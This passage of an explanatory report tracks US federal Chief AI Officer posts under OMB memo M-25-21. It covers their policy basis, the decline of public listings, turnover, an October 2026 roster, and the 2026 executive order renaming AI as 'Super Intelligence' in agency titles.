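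The CAIO can also certify small, temporary pilot programs, which exempts them from the minimum practices. For everything else, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts the CAIOs among the structures that Trump's OMB left in place. The posts did remain, but their purpose shifted. In the memo's overview, Vought wrote that the CAIO would "champion" the agency's AI goals, and he listed bureaucratic bottlenecks among the problems to fix. Denford and colleagues call the new approach "adoption-led governance" and expect agencies to judge their CAIOs mainly on whether they get AI systems into use.

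The CAIO Council also continued. OMB had until 2 July 2025 to convene it under the new memo. It includes the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and OMB can add other agencies. The council will end in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

### Whether a statute requires the post

The post appears to be based on OMB policy alone. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, but OMB chose to include the CAIO in it. Vought cites a section of the Advancing American AI Act for the duty to inventory AI uses, and a section of the AI in Government Act for the duty to publish compliance plans. He cites only two executive orders for the CAIO clause, which he describes as consistent with them.

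In September 2025, the GAO included "Ensure the agency has a chief AI officer" in its summary of 94 current AI requirements from laws, executive orders and guidance. It did not check whether agencies had met the requirements. OMB declined to meet with the auditors for the review and did not respond to their draft.

The requirement is OMB policy, so OMB could change or drop it without asking Congress. It could do so when it next updates the memo, which the AI in Government Act requires by 3 April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. If OMB dropped the requirement, many agencies would still have to comply with Trump's 2020 order, which requires only "responsible officials".

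### Fewer names on the public record

AI.gov listed many CAIOs in October 2024, but the list was gone by summer 2025. When FedScoop tried to compile its own list that year, it could identify only 17 of the roughly two dozen officials who should have sat on the CAIO Council.

FedScoop's result does not show that the other agencies had no CAIO, because M-25-21, like M-24-10, does not require agencies to publish the officer's name. Agencies still have to notify OMB within 30 days when the officer changes or the post becomes vacant.

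As of July 2026, the Chief AI Officers Council's website listed 21 member agencies but named only one person, the council's chair. It left out three of the traditional 24 CFO Act agencies: the Small Business Administration, the Social Security Administration and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whose remaining work the State Department took over in July 2025. The first two should have had seats under M-25-21, so either the page was incomplete or they were not taking part.

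Compliance plans became one of the better places to find a CAIO's name, because agencies had to publish new ones by 30 September 2025 and some named the CAIO. But a plan only shows who held the post when the agency wrote it. For example, the Department of the Interior's plan lists Jay McMaster as CAIO, while McMaster's LinkedIn profile gives the title AI systems architect from February 2026.

Researchers have had trouble with the same gaps. In June 2026, Denford and colleagues used data from Leadership Connect, a commercial directory of officials, to list nine members of the "current Trump-era council". One of the nine is Jonathan Mayer, who left the Department of Justice in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. The list also omits Zach Whitman, CAIO at the General Services Administration since November 2023, and Antoine McCord, who was then CAIO at Homeland Security, although both agencies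 belong to the council. The list is therefore not a reliable guide to who was in office.

### Turnover

By October 2026, enough CAIOs had left for researchers to study their later careers. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officers and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This fits agencies' preference for appointing existing officials.

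The count of 27 departures is a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a turnover rate. Dividing it by the 80 officers the Stanford team found in October 2024 would be wrong because some who left may have started later, and one agency can lose several officers in turn.

Turnover was rapid at the National Science Foundation, for example, where Thu Williams was acting CAIO for nine months and left in January 2026. GovCIO Media reports that Michael Hauck has since become acting CAIO, though the agency's website does not list Hauck in the role. At the State Department, Amy Ritualo became acting CAIO when Matthew Graviss left in January 2025 and was still acting CAIO 21 months later.

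Some departures had nothing to do with the change of president. McCord became CAIO at Homeland Security in March 2025, under Trump, and held the post until August 2026. Mark Gray, CAIO at the Federal Trade Commission since 2023, left in July 2026, a year and a half into Trump's term.

A few officers have served under both presidents. Christopher Alvares has been CAIO at the Department of Agriculture since 2023, and Whitman's time at the General Services Administration also began before M-24-10. Mangala Kuppa at the Department of Labor and Vijay Sharma at the Department of Education both appear in Brookings' list of Biden-era council members and in GovCIO Media's latest roster.

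### Who held the posts in October 2026

GovCIO Media last updated its roster on 19 October 2026. It has entries for 21 of the traditional 24 CFO Act agencies and names an officer at 16 of them.

| Status on 19 October 2026 | CFO Act agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Named, and not described as acting | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Interior, Labor, Treasury, Environmental Protection Agency, General Services Administration | 9 |
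| Named as acting | Health and Human Services, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management | 7 |
| "Unknown" | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration | 5 |
| No entry | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration, USAID | 3 |

Some of the 16 named officers may not hold the post. McMaster may no longer be CAIO at the Department of the Interior. The Office of Personnel Management named Perryn Ashmore as acting CAIO in its 2025 compliance plan, but Ashmore's LinkedIn profile lists a different job there. For the Department of Education, GovCIO Media relies on Sharma's LinkedIn profile, which lists the title as "Lead AI Officer".

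Acting officers were more common than in June 2024, when OMB's roster showed four at the 24 large agencies. Three of those four agencies had acting officers again in October 2026: the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Transportation and the Office of Personnel Management. M-25-21 does not bar acting officers, so these agencies still met the requirement.

"Unknown" means that GovCIO Media could not identify a CAIO from public information. It does not mean that the post was vacant, and the evidence differs considerably among the five agencies:

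- **Justice** has the longest gap. GovCIO Media names nobody after Mayer, who left in early 2025, which makes this the likeliest long vacancy of the five.
- **Energy** has a deputy CAIO, Helena Fu, according to Fu's LinkedIn profile. A deputy suggests that the department has, or recently had, a chief. Dario Gil, the under secretary for science, leads its AI work more broadly.
- **Homeland Security** lost McCord in August 2026. Kyle Schutt took over as acting CIO, but it is unclear whether Schutt also became CAIO.
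- **Housing and Urban Development** is in a similar position. Eric Sidle was both CIO and CAIO before moving to the Department of the Interior. David Julian succeeded Sidle as CIO, and may or may not have taken on the second role.
- **Social Security** had only just lost its head of technology, customer data and AI, Brian Peltier, who announced his departure that same month.

Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development each had one person serving as both CIO and Chief AI Officer, so when that person left, both posts opened. Each agency then announced a new CIO without making clear who was responsible for AI. This is a practical drawback of combining the jobs, at least for people outside the agency who want to know whom to contact.

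Even a real vacancy would not necessarily violate M-25-21. The memo gave agencies 60 days to have a CAIO in place but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. An agency that had a CAIO in June 2025, later lost that person and told OMB within 30 days would have met every explicit deadline, though leaving the post empty for a year would be hard to reconcile with the memo's purpose.

The fall from 24 named officers in October 2024 to 16 two years later may also overstate the change. The Stanford team searched every agency systematically, whereas GovCIO Media listed prominent officials and did not cover three of the agencies. Public information has still clearly declined, because a trade publication specializing in federal technology could not establish who led AI at the Department of Justice.

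Much less is known about smaller agencies. GovCIO Media's roster covers only a few, so it can't be used to update the Stanford count for them. The National Archives, which was on OMB's list in June 2024, now has "N/A" in place of a name, and its CIO and chief innovation officer share oversight of AI. Denford and colleagues, who use a larger total of 441 federal agencies, found that only 28 had AI contracts in 2026. Agencies can use AI without a contract of their own, but many small ones probably have little for a CAIO to do.

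CAIO posts at agencies within departments changed too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, appointed Lisa Einstein as its first CAIO in August 2024. Einstein resigned in February 2025, and GovCIO Media could not identify a successor. Jeremy Walsh became the Food and Drug Administration's first CAIO in early 2025 and left in June 2026. The agency's top AI official is now a deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence.

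### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the change applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

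The order also keeps the existing legal definition of AI and applies it to "Super Intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Ordinary software that predicts which claims are fraudulent could therefore count as Super Intelligence, although in the technology industry the term usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the immediate change as linguistic. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, but only Congress can enact one.

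M-25-21 was already in force when Trump signed the order, so it still requires a "Chief AI Officer", but an agency can meet that requirement with an official who has the new title. By 19 October, GovCIO Media's roster included chief SI officers at the Treasury (Paras Malik) and the Federal Trade Commission (Marco Peraza). NASA had an acting "chief data and super intelligence officer", and the Department of Health and Human Services had also adopted the new wording. Most of the other officers on the roster still had AI in their titles.

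The State Department went further than many agencies in adopting the term "super intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that an internal cable required the term in emails, speeches and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Cameron Stanley still leads it and announced that its programs would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions listed other senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven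 Smart System, the office's main AI program for military command. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were unfilled.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force advises on AI strategy across the government and does not replace the CAIOs, so an agency with a seat on it does not necessarily have a CAIO.

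Agencies have adopted the new vocabulary unevenly. Giella reported on 6 December that officials had mostly complied but that both terms still appeared on some departments' websites. The State Department described one program on a web page as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Six of the 12 research projects listed in a Department of Energy announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names.

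CAIOs are harder to count now that agencies use two titles for the post. Repeating the Stanford team's search for "Chief AI Officer of" could miss officers at the Treasury or the Federal Trade Commission, so a new count would have to search for both titles.
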